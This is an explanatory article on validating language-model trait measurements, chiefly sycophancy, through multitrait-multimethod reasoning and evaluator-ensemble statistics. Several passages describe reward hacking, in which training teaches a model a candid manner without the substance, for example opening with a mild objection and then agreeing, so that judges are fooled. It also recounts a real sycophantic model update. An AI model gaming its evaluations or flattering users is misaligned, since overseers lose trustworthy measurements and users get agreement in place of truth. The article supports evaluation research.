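# Checking a language model's traits by several methods when training may have targeted the measurements

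## Four ways to measure a model's traits, and how training can reach each

A trait of a language model is a lasting tendency to act in a certain way across situations. Companies that build chat assistants try to measure traits such as honesty and caution before they release a new version. Sycophancy is a good example because researchers have measured it in very different ways. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026) gives the most common definition in the field, which is that a sycophantic model favors responses that fit the user's beliefs over truthful ones. Dictionary definitions also include flattery, insincerity and the hope of some advantage.

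Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new assistant is more sycophantic than the old one. The developer can ask the assistant, have another language model rate its replies, count how often it abandons correct answers when a user objects, or examine its activations, the numbers its internal layers compute as it processes text. Each method yields a score that is only a measure of the trait. In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske, writing about human subjects, argued that a claim about a trait needs agreement between different methods. Unlike a psychologist, a developer can keep retraining the model until its scores improve.

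### Asking the model

In self-report, the model under study produces its own score. For example, a questionnaire item might read "I tend to agree with people even when I think they are wrong", and the developer records the model's answer on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

Because models choose their words partly at random, a single answer is weak evidence of a trait. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave models two questionnaires written for people, one on broad personality dimensions and one on self-control. They asked every item three times under each combination of three system prompts (standing instructions that precede a conversation) and three randomness settings, for a total of 27 answers per item.

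Reading the average as a trait score assumes that the answer depends on how the assistant behaves with users. This is at least plausible for people, who remember some of what they have done, but an assistant usually has no record of its other conversations. Its answer comes from its weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. Training may have shaped these weights with a lot of text about how AI assistants are supposed to be. Han and colleagues list further doubts from earlier work: answers shift with the wording of the prompt, and a model's training data may include a published questionnaire. An item on sycophancy also has a fairly obvious "good" answer.

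### Having a judge rate the replies

In a judge rating, a second language model reads the conversation and scores it against a rubric, a set of written criteria. The scale by Rehani and colleagues, for example, has eight statements about the chatbot, each rated from 1 to 5. Three concern uncritical agreement (the chatbot supported the user's viewpoint, disagreed with the user's points, questioned the user's assumptions), three concern obsequiousness (excessive flattery, eagerness to please, trying to get into the user's good graces), and two concern excitement about the conversation. The items on disagreeing and questioning are reverse-scored, so a 2 on "disagreed" adds 4 to the total. Rehani and colleagues developed the scale with human raters and later gave it to language models. Only the language models' scores count as judge ratings here.

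The total can be read as a trait score only if the judge interprets the statements as their writers intended and other features of a reply, such as its length or polish, don't affect the rating. The rubric must also fit the trait. On this scale, a reply that supports the user's viewpoint scores as more sycophantic even if the user is right, and a cheerful reply gains points for excitement even if it contradicts the user. Rehani and colleagues chose this design because they wanted a measure for conversations about relationships and moral dilemmas, where no answer key exists. But a developer who applies the same rubric to factual questions is measuring a reply's manner, and has to assume that its manner matches its substance.

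### Counting abandoned answers

On factual questions a developer can do without a rater. The assistant answers a question, the user objects without offering any evidence, and the assistant answers again. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) defines the flip rate as the probability that the second answer is wrong, given that the first was right:

flip rate = (answers right at first and wrong after pushback) / (answers right at first)

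If the assistant answers 150 of 200 questions correctly and abandons 45 of those correct answers under pushback, its flip rate is 30%. A short program can compute this rate by comparing answers with a key.

Restricting the flip rate to answers that were right at first matters because, as Huang and Zhang (2026) point out in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, a rate that counts every change of answer does not distinguish corrections from capitulations. For the same reason, *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) separates "unsupported yielding", where the model drops a correct answer without new information from the user, from "rational updating", where it drops a wrong answer after seeing relevant evidence. An assistant that never changed its answers would have a flip rate of zero but would fail every test of updating.

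Some answers would have changed without the user's objection. Huang and Zhang therefore replay each conversation with only the objection deleted, and subtract the rate of changed answers in the replays from the original rate. If the assistant changes 12 of its 150 correct answers (8%) in the replays, the objections account for 22 of the original 30 percentage points.

Even the corrected figure depends on which questions the developer picked. An assistant that was unsure of an answer may change it for reasons that have little to do with pleasing anyone. For questions with two possible verdicts, Huang and Zhang measure a model's uncertainty as u = 1 − |2p − 1|, where p is the share of its repeated answers that favor one of the verdicts. The value of u is 0 when all 21 answers agree and about 0.86 when they split 12 to 9. Treating a flip rate as a trait score means assuming that the mix of firm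 and shaky answers in the test resembles the mix in real use.

The experimenter also chooses what the scripted user says. Huang and Zhang distinguish a user who asserts the opposite verdict from one who merely challenges the answer. Han and colleagues used moral dilemmas with no correct answer. The model first answered without seeing a user's opinion, then saw the same question preceded by a conflicting opinion from the user. Any move toward the user's opinion counted as conformity. These are all behavioral measures of sycophancy, but they may not rank models in the same order. They all rely on the assumption that the assistant treats the scripted user as it would treat a real one. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, would undermine that assumption.

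### Reading the activations

An internal measure bypasses the assistant's words, or at least tries to. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains a common recipe, the persona vector. It begins with a written definition of the trait. The one in *Steering at the Source* (2026), for example, describes a model that emphasizes praise and agreement and adapts its views to the user's, even at the cost of accuracy. From such a definition a strong language model writes pairs of system prompts, one meant to bring the trait out and one meant to suppress it. The assistant answers questions under both. For each answer the researcher takes the activations at one layer, averages them over the words of the answer, and then subtracts the mean of one group from the mean of the other:

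v = (mean activations of sycophantic answers) − (mean activations of non-sycophantic answers)

The result v is a direction in the space of possible activations. To score a new conversation, the researcher projects its activations a onto v by computing a·v / ‖v‖, which measures how far they extend in that direction. In a toy network with two activations, group means of (2, 1) and (0, 1) give v = (2, 0), so a conversation with activations (1.5, 3) scores 1.5. The second activation doesn't affect the score because its mean was the same in both groups. Lambert notes that researchers can forecast the reply from the projection at the last word of the prompt, before the assistant has written anything.

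A projection of 1.5 means "fairly sycophantic" only if several conditions hold. The network must represent the trait along something close to a single direction. The two groups of answers must differ in sycophancy itself, not in something that accompanies it, such as words of praise or the mere presence of an instruction to flatter. *Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits* (2025) proposes comparing a sycophancy direction with directions for ordinary personality traits such as agreeableness. If two of these directions nearly coincide, the projection cannot distinguish the two traits. A direction computed on an earlier version of the model must also keep its meaning after further training changes the weights.

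No single method can settle differences in how studies define a trait. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) observes that studies use different concepts of sycophancy, which limits comparisons between them. It also observes that the word implies behavior aimed at human approval, although most tests involve no humans. So when a questionnaire and a flip rate disagree, one of them may be wrong, or they may be accurately measuring different things that are both called sycophancy.

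### How training changes what a score means

In practice, the developer is changing the assistant, often by reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the procedure. The developer gives the model a prompt, the model writes responses, some process rates them, and an update to the weights makes higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. The rating, called the reward, usually combines several signals, such as correctness, safety and users' approval, and how much each signal counts shapes the resulting model.

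A judge reward is a reward based on another language model's rating. *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's early account of how it trained its assistant Claude, describes one version, in which AI feedback based on a list of written principles replaced human feedback in selecting the more harmless output. A developer can use the same method to target a single trait, such as sycophancy, by rewarding low scores on a rubric that measures it.

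Character training shapes a model to fit a written description of the desired character. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) set out the values and behavior that Anthropic intends for Claude, and they say the document plays a crucial role in training. Willison (2024) quotes an older description of the steps by Anthropic. Claude writes messages that a person might send and that relate to a trait, produces several responses to each, and ranks its own responses by how well they fit the trait. A preference model learns to predict such rankings and then supplies the training signal.

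*Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025), the first openly published implementation, goes further. It gave each of eleven personas, including a sycophantic one, a constitution of about ten first-person statements. A teacher model answered prompts with the constitution in view, and training made the student model prefer those answers to its own. The student then wrote 10,000 texts about itself in response to ten prompts, including a request for a long encyclopedia-style biography covering its character, beliefs and values. It was trained on these texts and on 2,000 conversations between two copies of itself.

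After such training, a questionnaire item is no longer a neutral test, because the model has practiced describing itself in the desired terms. To avoid this problem in their own evaluation, Maiya and colleagues told the model to choose one of two traits and adopt it without naming it, then had a judge infer the choice from the reply.

This worry is an instance of Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once pressure is put on it for control, and the popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) expresses the law as M = G + ξ, where M is the measure, G is the goal and ξ is the discrepancy between them. For example, M could be the judge's score for candor, G the assistant's actual candor, and ξ everything else that affects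 the score. Training can raise M through either term. The assistant might stop caving in to users, which raises G, or it might learn to open each reply with a mild objection and then agree with everything, which raises ξ.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four mechanisms behind the law, including the regressional and the extremal. In the regressional kind, a basketball team that drafts players by height alone gets very tall players but not the best ones, because height and skill correlate imperfectly. In the extremal kind, optimization leads to cases so unusual that the old correlation no longer holds, such as replies unlike any that the rubric's authors had seen when they checked the rubric.

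Lambert distinguishes this failure, over-optimization, from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new ones, whereas an over-optimized model has become better at getting a high score, even on new examples. Fresh test questions will therefore not expose over-optimization if the same judge scores them, but a different method of measurement might.

### Three forms of optimization pressure

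Optimization pressure is any process that favors models or outputs with better scores. Its most direct form is training on the score itself. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company scored responses for sycophancy in conversations representative of real use, then used that score as a reward signal. The card does not specify whether people or a model assigned the scores. A later drop in that score is the result the training aimed for, and is weak evidence about anything else.

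Choosing between trained models by a score also biases the chosen model's score, even if the score is never used to update the weights. Suppose ten candidate assistants are equally sycophantic, and a test for sycophancy has independent, normally distributed errors. The candidate with the best result will on average look about one and a half standard deviations better than it is, because the developer picked it for that result. This kind of selection is routine. Lambert describes how laboratories compare training runs on a small number of favored evaluations, keep others aside as true tests, and do not disclose which are which. A method is therefore held out only if developers used it neither in training nor to choose between runs. For example, a flip rate is not held out if it decided which candidate to launch, even if nobody trained on it.

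Training on one score can also indirectly change another that nobody was targeting. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT markedly more sycophantic, and it began withdrawing the update three days later. The update included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, among other changes. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that the clicks, which can favor agreeable answers, likely amplified the shift. OpenAI chose to release the update after good results in automated evaluations and a trial with a small number of users, although some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off. No evaluation in the launch process tracked sycophancy.

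Training on one of the four measurements can change the other three, because the same weights produce the questionnaire answers, the replies that the judge reads, the behavior under pushback and the activations. A developer who trains only on the judge's score may therefore improve the other three results as well. A real reduction in sycophancy would have this effect, but so would teaching the assistant a general manner of appearing candid, if each method responded to that manner.

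Whether Campbell and Fiske's requirement still protects a conclusion under such pressure depends on the answers to three questions. When do the methods fail separately, so that one score changes while the others don't, and the disagreement serves as a warning? When do they fail together, so that they agree only because they share an error? If a developer optimizes all of them at once, does any check remain, or must at least one method be kept out of training and selection for agreement to count as evidence?

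## The multitrait-multimethod matrix and what it assumes

Agreement between two scores doesn't by itself show whether the methods both measured the trait correctly or both got it wrong. Campbell and Fiske (1959) addressed this problem for tests of people in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*. They observed that no test measures a trait alone. Some features of a test represent the trait, while others belong to the procedure and could appear in tests of other traits. They therefore call a test a "trait-method unit". Method variance is the variation in scores that comes from the procedure.

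An old example is the halo effect, in which a rater's general impression of a person influences every specific rating. In 1920 the psychologist Edward Thorndike pointed out that ratings of teachers' intelligence and of their voice quality correlated .63. (A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall in exact proportion, and 0 means that they have no linear relation.) Thorndike considered .63 unreasonably high, but he based that judgment only on common sense, and intelligent teachers may really speak better. Campbell and Fiske argued that separating the two explanations requires measuring several traits by several methods and comparing all the correlations.

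### Four kinds of correlation and four criteria

Suppose a developer scores a number of models on sycophancy and caution, each by self-report and by judge rating. The multitrait-multimethod matrix is the table of correlations among these four sets of scores. Campbell and Fiske sort its entries by what the two scores have in common:

| Trait | Method | Campbell and Fiske's term | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
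| same | same | reliability | self-reported sycophancy on two occasions |
| same | different | validity value | self-reported and judge-rated sycophancy |
| different | same | heterotrait-monomethod | self-reported sycophancy and self-reported caution |
| different | different | heterotrait-heteromethod | self-reported sycophancy and judge-rated caution |

The entries fall into blocks. Each method has a monomethod block, with its reliabilities and the correlations between its scores for different traits. Each pair of methods has a heteromethod block, with the validity values along the diagonal and the correlations between different traits on either side. Campbell and Fiske then set out four criteria:

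1. The validity values should differ significantly from zero and be large enough to justify further work. This is the evidence of convergence.
2. A validity value should exceed the correlations in its row and column between scores that share neither trait nor method. Self-reported sycophancy should go with judge-rated sycophancy more than with judge-rated caution.
3. A score should correlate more with the same trait measured by another method than with other traits measured by its own method.
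4. The traits should show the same pattern of correlations in every block. If sycophancy is closer to agreeableness than to caution in the questionnaires, it should be so in the judge's ratings too.

The last three criteria concern discriminant validity, which is whether a measure distinguishes its trait from other traits. In Campbell and Fiske's invented example matrix, the first trait correlates .57 across two methods. It correlates .51 with the second trait when the first method measures both, and .22 when a different method measures each. The first trait narrowly meets the third criterion because .57 exceeds .51. The gap between .51 and .22 indicates how much the first method contributes to its own scores.

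Real data did worse. In a 1934 study of schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of courtesy correlated .74 with their ratings of honesty, but only .13 with courtesy scores from a word-association test. In a 1937 study of rats, hunger and thirst, both measured in an activity wheel, correlated .87, about as highly as each measure correlated with itself on a retest. A test of "social intelligence" failed in another way, because its parts correlated less with one another than with parts of an ordinary test of mental alertness that used different tasks. Campbell and Fiske found more method variance than trait variance in the typical matrix, and they had not picked out bad examples.

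Language models can produce the same gap between convergence and discrimination. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) applied the first three criteria to models that play personas. Six traits, three pairs of methods and 20 combinations of persona design and answering model gave 360 tests. The first criterion held in 99% of them, the second in 79%, the third in 71%, and all three together in 68%. The failures clustered by trait, with respectfulness and emotional volatility passing every time, while creative imagination and intellectual curiosity were often not distinct from other traits. The average correlation between methods was strong, at .73, so reporting it alone would have hidden these failures.

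### Why the methods should differ as much as possible

Campbell and Fiske define reliability as agreement between two attempts to measure a trait by maximally similar methods, and validity as agreement between attempts by maximally different ones. Methods can be more or less independent, so reliability and validity lie on a continuum. Asking an assistant the same questions twice is at the reliability end, and comparing its answers with its flip rate is much closer to the validity end.

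Their largest data set shows what happens when methods overlap. It came from an assessment of first-year clinical psychology students, 124 of whom entered the analysis. Each student rated himself and three teammates, with whom he had lived for six days, on 22 traits. Staff members then rated the students after seeing both sets of ratings. Across the 22 traits, the validity values averaged .43 between staff and teammates but only .21 between teammates and self. Campbell and Fiske attribute the stronger agreement to several factors, including that staff and teammates both judged from the outside, that both scores combined three people's judgments, and that the staff had seen the teammates' ratings. They suspected that this last influence was small, but they still considered the comparison between teammates and self more trustworthy, despite its lower correlations.

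Campbell and Fiske advise researchers to choose methods that they have no prior reason to think share method variance. If the trait rules that out, researchers should vary the source of the data, the situation, the observers' roles and the scoring procedure. Two clearly distinct methods are enough to demonstrate convergence, as long as different traits correlate only weakly across them. Discrimination is never complete, because a researcher can only show that a measure differs from the other traits in the matrix. If the matrix includes caution but not politeness, a sycophancy score that is unrelated to caution may still measure politeness.

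When two methods fail to converge, one of them may be measuring something else, or neither may be adequate. There may also be no single trait, only separate tendencies specific to each test. An assistant that flatters users about their poems but corrects them firmly about arithmetic could produce this result even if both methods were sound.

### A worked example

A simple model makes the argument exact. Each score is the sum of a trait part, a method part and noise:

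score = a × trait + b × method + noise

In this invented example, a and b, called loadings, are both .6, and every factor and every score has a variance of 1. The trait then accounts for .6² = 36% of the variance in a score, the method for another 36%, and noise for the remaining 28%. If all the factors are uncorrelated, two scores correlate only through a factor they share. Scores for the same trait from two methods correlate .6 × .6 = .36. Scores for two different traits from one method also correlate .36, even though the traits themselves are uncorrelated. Scores that share neither trait nor method correlate 0.

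Now let the two method factors correlate .7, perhaps because both methods respond to polished language. Agreement on the same trait rises to

.36 + (.6 × .6 × .7) = .612

This greatly improves convergence but not validity, since each score still correlates only .6 with the trait. The average of the two scores is a worse measure of the trait when the methods are correlated. It correlates about .67 with the trait, compared with about .73 when the methods are uncorrelated and their errors partly cancel.

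Campbell and Fiske foresaw this case, noting that when methods overlap, every correlation in the heteromethod block goes up, including those between different traits. In the example, different traits measured by different methods now correlate .25, but the same-trait correlation of .61 is still .36 higher. A researcher can therefore still judge relative validity, meaning how far same-trait correlations exceed those between different traits, but can't take the .61 at face value.

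The third criterion, which tests discrimination, gives less protection here. When the methods are uncorrelated, the scores fail it, because same-trait agreement (.36) only equals the correlation between different traits measured by one method (.36). When the methods are correlated, the scores pass easily (.61 against .36), because the shared error raises same-trait agreement even though the measures are just as poor.

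A different kind of shared error leaves even less trace. Suppose the method factors are uncorrelated again, but training has taught the assistant a candid manner without the substance. This manner affects both the self-report and the judge rating of sycophancy, and neither score for caution. Give it a loading of .4 in both sycophancy scores, taken out of the noise. Agreement on sycophancy becomes .36 + .16 = .52, and nothing else in the matrix moves:

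| Two scores with | Uncorrelated methods | Method factors correlate .7 | Shared error on sycophancy only |
|---|---|---|---|
| same trait (sycophancy), different methods | .36 | .61 | .52 |
| different traits, same method | .36 | .36 | .36 |
| different traits, different methods | .00 | .25 | .00 |

In the last column, the sycophancy scores meet the first three criteria, and no correlation between different traits indicates a problem. Campbell and Fiske wrote that in practice one can perhaps hope only for evidence of "common variance specific to a trait", beyond what the methods share. The candid manner fits that description as well as real candor does. Only a method that the manner doesn't affect, such as measuring the flip rate under pushback, could distinguish the two.

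### Estimating method variance, and the shortage of models

Psychologists later turned the equation into factor models that estimate the loadings from data. In the original version, the correlated-trait–correlated-method model, each score loads on one trait factor and one method factor, and factors may correlate only with others of the same kind. Software searches for the values that best reproduce the observed matrix. The squared method loading is the estimated share of a score's variance that comes from the method.

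Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, call this model the conceptual gold standard but not an empirical one. The software often fails to settle on a solution or returns impossible values such as negative variances, even with data simulated to fit the model. Researchers therefore use restricted versions. One forces the method factors to be uncorrelated, another drops one of the method factors, and a third replaces these factors with correlations among the parts of the scores that the traits don't explain. These versions are more stable, but each limits the method effects it can represent, and experts don't agree on which to use.

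Such a restriction can distort the estimates without worsening the fit. In the invented example where the method factors correlate .7, a model that forces them to be uncorrelated can still reproduce every entry in the matrix exactly. But its estimate of the trait's share of the variance is 61% instead of the true 36%, its estimate of the method's share is 11% instead of 36%, and its estimate of the correlation between the two traits is .41. Because the fit is perfect, a researcher could reject this solution only by knowing beforehand that the traits are unrelated. This is why Campbell and Fiske suggest including at least two traits that theory expects to be independent.

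Campbell and Fiske discuss a real case of the same ambiguity, a test of mechanical and electrical knowledge with verbal and pictorial items. The psychologist Philip Vernon had estimated that a general factor accounted for 61% of the systematic variance, the form of the items for about 21% and their content for about 11%. The general factor might be real competence from working in industrial shops, or something both forms of the test shared, such as the multiple-choice format or the test-takers' motivation. Campbell and Fiske considered it uninterpretable until someone added methods and traits that differed more.

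Marsh and colleagues propose returning to the original criteria. They measure each combination of trait and method with several items, estimate correlations free of random measurement error, and then formally test the criteria on those correlations. This improves on reading a matrix by eye, but it removes only random error, so an error that two methods share would remain. Their demonstration also used survey data with a sample size of 18,047.

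Studies of language models have far fewer than 18,047 different models to work with. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) built its matrix from 25. With 25 independent cases, an observed correlation of .36 has a 95% confidence interval from about −.04 to .66. That interval includes both zero, which would mean no convergence, and the .61 that the correlated methods produced. Narrowing it to about .10 on either side would take about 300 models, and more if many of them are closely related. Fitting a factor model with dozens of unknowns to data from 25 models is even less likely to succeed.

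Restricted range adds to the difficulty. Campbell and Fiske warn that correlations shrink when a sample varies little on a trait. If developers have trained most of the available models to score low on sycophancy, two sound methods may correlate weakly because the models differ so little on that trait.

### Two questionnaires are still one method

Researchers can get more cases by varying the prompt. In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) gave 18 models two questionnaires, one with 300 items and one with 44, on the Big Five personality dimensions (extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness). Each prompt included one of 50 short self-descriptions, such as that of a person who likes to remodel homes, and asked the model to answer accordingly. Combining these with five wordings of the instructions and five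 of the answer scale gave 1,250 simulated respondents per model.

They measured convergence by correlating each trait's score on the long questionnaire with its score on the short one. For discrimination, they required this correlation to exceed the correlations with the other four traits by at least .40 on average. GPT-4o met both standards, with an average convergence of .90 and an average difference of .48. GPT-3.5 Turbo had an average convergence of .84 but a difference of only .28, so its scores for different traits correlated about .56 in absolute value. Llama 2-Chat 13B was similar, at .82 and .29. Base models, which have had no training to follow instructions, mostly showed no convergence.

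These figures are good evidence about the questionnaires as instruments. A convergence of .90 is more than random answering could produce, and the discriminant criterion identified models whose answers barely separated one trait from another. But both questionnaires are self-report. In each, a model rates short statements on a five-point scale under the same self-description, so a habit of choosing the more admirable answer would affect both. On Campbell and Fiske's continuum, the comparison is therefore nearer to reliability than to validity. The correlations also run across prompts given to one model, so they show that the model plays a described person consistently in two formats, but not that the questionnaires can rank different models by their own lasting tendencies. In a separate experiment that went beyond questionnaires, Serapio-García and colleagues found that prompting for a personality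 changed the social media posts a model wrote.

Campbell and Fiske include a human data set that shows how much a second questionnaire can make the first look more valid than it is. People filled in a personality inventory and rated themselves directly on the same five traits, and their peers also rated them. The inventory and the self-ratings agreed at an average of .52. Agreement with the peers' ratings was lower, at .33 for the inventory and .39 for the self-ratings. Campbell and Fiske treat the .52 as inflated because two reports by the same person share method variance.

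### What happens when people want to look good

Psychologists have long tested the idea on the Big Five. In self-reports the five traits correlate with one another, although the theory presents them as separate dimensions. Some psychologists take these correlations as a sign of broader traits above the five, and others take them as bias. Biesanz and West (2004), in *Towards understanding assessments of the big five*, compared self-reports collected on three occasions with reports by the person, a peer and a parent. The self-reports were stable across occasions, but the traits were moderately intercorrelated. The different informants agreed about each trait, and Biesanz and West found no evidence of correlation between different traits across informants.

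This pattern matches the invented example with uncorrelated methods. Broader traits should also show up across informants, so the result is evidence against them and for method variance. It isn't conclusive, because Campbell and Fiske note that a zero correlation can also arise when traits correlate negatively and methods positively. Still, repeating the self-report three times would not have revealed the problem, because a consistent bias also produces stable results.

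Unlike these people, job applicants have an obvious reason to aim for a particular score. Schmit and Ryan (1993), in *The Big-5 in Personnel-Selection*, tested whether a Big Five questionnaire yields the same five-factor structure for students and for applicants. The five-factor model fit the students' answers but not the applicants'. They suggest that an "ideal-employee factor" was present in the applicant sample. An applicant who tries to look like a model employee on every item raises their scores for conscientiousness, agreeableness and emotional stability together. If applicants differ in how far they do this, these traits will correlate more strongly, whatever the applicants are like at work.

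Later evidence is less clear. *Personality Test Validation Research* (2003), a Virginia Tech review of studies on applicants and current employees, found almost no sign that correlations between traits differ between the two groups. Schmit and Ryan had instead compared applicants with students, and employees may also want to look good on a test their employer gives them. Still, the review leaves the ideal-employee factor as a plausible effect of incentives, but not an established one. There is much stronger evidence that self-reports contain method variance than that wanting a job always increases it.

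Even severe distortion by the applicant mainly affects one method. Claiming to be meticulous on a form doesn't change what a former colleague remembers, so a researcher who asks the colleague may find a disagreement. Campbell and Fiske's remedy works here because the errors in the two reports have separate causes. In their examples, errors overlap because of the testing arrangements, such as a common format or staff who have read the teammates' ratings, and a researcher can often find the overlap by examining those arrangements.

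The matrix therefore assumes that nobody selected the method errors for agreement, an assumption Campbell and Fiske had little reason to state. No one in the assessment study altered the students until their self-ratings and their teammates' ratings both looked good. A developer can do this to a model by training on several scores or by searching for a candidate that does well on all of them. This process keeps versions that are truly less sycophantic, but also versions whose errors on the questionnaire and the judge's rubric both happen to be favorable. Methods that were independent when the developer chose them can then agree because favorable errors were selected on both, even though neither the questionnaire nor the rubric has changed.

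## How shared error grows under optimization

Selecting for good scores produces false agreement only if one error can raise several scores at once. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) calculates how much damage such an error can do. The preprint considers several similar evaluators, such as language-model judges, that score the same replies on the same scale, which is a simpler case than four different methods. Most of the central results need only a few lines of algebra.

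### What averaging removes

Suppose J evaluators rate a reply for candor, the opposite of sycophancy. In the simplest version of Afrin and Shihab's model, the score from evaluator j is

score_j = q + c + u_j

Here q is the reply's true quality, c is an error that all the evaluators share, and u_j is evaluator j's own error. For example, c includes the error when every evaluator mistakes a mild opening objection for candor, and u_j includes the error when only evaluator j marks down exclamation marks. Both errors vary from reply to reply and average to zero over the possible replies to a prompt. Afrin and Shihab separately treat any bias that is the same for every reply to a prompt, because it can't change which reply scores highest.

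Averaging the J scores makes the evaluators' own errors partly cancel but leaves c at full size. Let each evaluator's total error have variance σ², and let ρ be the correlation between two evaluators' errors. The shared part then has variance ρσ² and the evaluator's own part (1 − ρ)σ². Averaging J independent errors divides their variance by J, so the variance of the mean error is

ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/J = σ²(1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

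J independent evaluators would have a mean error with variance σ²/J. Comparing the two expressions gives the effective number of evaluators:

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

This is the number of independent evaluators whose average would be equally accurate. Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that a set of dependent sources provides as much information as a smaller number of independent ones.

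With four evaluators and σ² = 1, the mean error has a variance of .25 and the effective number of evaluators is 4 if their errors are unrelated (ρ = 0). If ρ = .5, the variance is .625 and the effective number is 1.6. Adding evaluators of the same kind helps little, because at ρ = .5 the variance can't fall below .5 and the effective number can't exceed 2. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports an effective number of 2.18 for a real panel of nine judges. Requiring a reply to pass every evaluator, instead of averaging the scores, doesn't remove the shared error c either, because c is part of every score.

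### What disagreement reveals

Afrin and Shihab measure disagreement as the average squared distance of the scores from their mean. Both q and c raise every score by the same amount, so both vanish when one subtracts the mean. Only the evaluators' own errors remain, and the expected disagreement is

σ²(1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J

In the example, the disagreement is .75 for unrelated errors and .375 for ρ = .5. The disagreement and the variance of the mean error always add up to σ², which is 1 here. So if the evaluators' total error stays the same, closer agreement means a less accurate average. Adding a new shared error to the existing errors doesn't change the disagreement.

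### Why scores alone can't identify shared error

Suppose four judges score a reply's candor at 8, 6, 7.5 and 6.5 points. Its true candor could be 7, with individual judges' errors of +1, −1, +0.5 and −0.5. The same scores would also result if its true candor were 5 and a shared error added 2 points to every score, on top of the same individual errors.

Afrin and Shihab's proof generalizes this example. Take any quantity h that varies from reply to reply and averages zero. Add h to the true quality of each reply and subtract it from every evaluator's error. The shared error is now different, but every score is the same, and so is every statistic computed from the scores. More replies or a better formula can't solve this problem. The developer needs either additional assumptions or an anchor, a separate measurement of the same quality from outside the panel.

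*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) models judges' scores as the result of a hidden quality and hidden confounders. It estimates both without ground truth, then has to determine which hidden factor is the quality. The method relies on assumptions in much the same way as the factor models that psychologists fit to a multitrait-multimethod matrix.

An anchor has its own error, so its score is q + η, where η has variance τ². Subtracting this score from the panel's mean score removes q and leaves the panel's mean error minus η. If the mean error and η are uncorrelated, the variance of the difference overstates the variance of the mean error by τ². Because η enters every evaluator's estimated error equally, it looks like an error that the evaluators share.

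A second anchor corrects this. The two-anchor estimator subtracts each anchor from the mean score, multiplies the two differences for each reply, and averages the products over replies. If the two anchors' errors are unrelated to each other and to the evaluators' errors, every term that contains an anchor's error averages to zero, leaving only the variance of the mean error. Afrin and Shihab simulated the example with four evaluators and ρ = .5, where the true variance is .625. As they raised the anchor noise τ² from 0 to 1, the one-anchor estimate rose from .62 to 1.63, while the two-anchor estimate stayed at .62. The simulation confirms the algebra, but it can't show that real anchors have unrelated errors.

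Noise in an anchor makes the evaluators look worse than they are. An anchor that shares their error makes them look better than they are, which is more dangerous. If the anchor also scores an opening objection as candor, subtracting its score removes c along with q, and in the example the estimated variance falls from .625 to .125. Afrin and Shihab therefore find two anchors most credible when they work by different mechanisms, such as an exact check against an answer key and a held-out judge. When they compared two reward models (models trained to predict which replies people prefer) from different families as anchors, the scores had a rank correlation of .42 on math word problems and −.21 on open-ended prompts. This is discouraging for sycophancy, because the conversations where an anchor is most needed have no answer key.

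In *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor–Judge Error Correlation*, Sunkavalli (2026) tries to estimate how far each anchor shares the judges' error instead of assuming that it doesn't. The method needs at least two judges, at least two anchors and a single shared error factor. It still counts an error that affects all judges and anchors equally as quality. Sunkavalli tested the model's assumptions on two real panels, one of human raters and one of language models from six providers. Both panels failed these tests, so the estimator has yet to produce a valid result for a real panel.

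### Choosing the best of many candidates

Now suppose the developer generates K candidates and keeps the one with the highest mean score. That score overstates true quality by that candidate's mean error, which can't be greater than the largest mean error among the K candidates.

To bound that largest error, Afrin and Shihab assume that the errors are sub-Gaussian, which means that extreme values are no more likely than under a normal distribution with some variance v. For any positive number λ, the exponential of λ times the largest error is at most the sum of the K exponentials, one for each candidate. Under the assumption, each exponential averages at most exp(λ²v/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by λ gives

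expected largest error ≤ (log K)/λ + λv/2

The right side is smallest at λ = √(2 log K / v), which yields the bound

expected overstatement ≤ √(2v log K)

with the natural logarithm. The constant v is never smaller than the variance of the mean error, and for normal errors the two can be equal. With 100 candidates, the bound is about 1.5 for the unrelated evaluators and about 2.4 for the correlated ones. It grows slowly with the search, so going from 100 candidates to 10,000 multiplies both figures by only 1.4.

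The actual overstatement is usually smaller than the bound, because a candidate can also win by being good. If true candor is normally distributed with a variance of 1 across the candidates, and unrelated to the errors, the expected values are as follows:

| Average of four evaluators, best of 100 candidates | ρ = 0 | ρ = .5 |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the mean error | .25 | .625 |
| Effective number of evaluators | 4 | 1.6 |
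| Expected disagreement | .75 | .375 |
| Upper bound on overstatement | 1.52 | 2.40 |
| Mean score of the chosen candidate | 2.80 | 3.20 |
| True candor of the chosen candidate | 2.24 | 1.97 |
| Overstatement | .56 | 1.23 |

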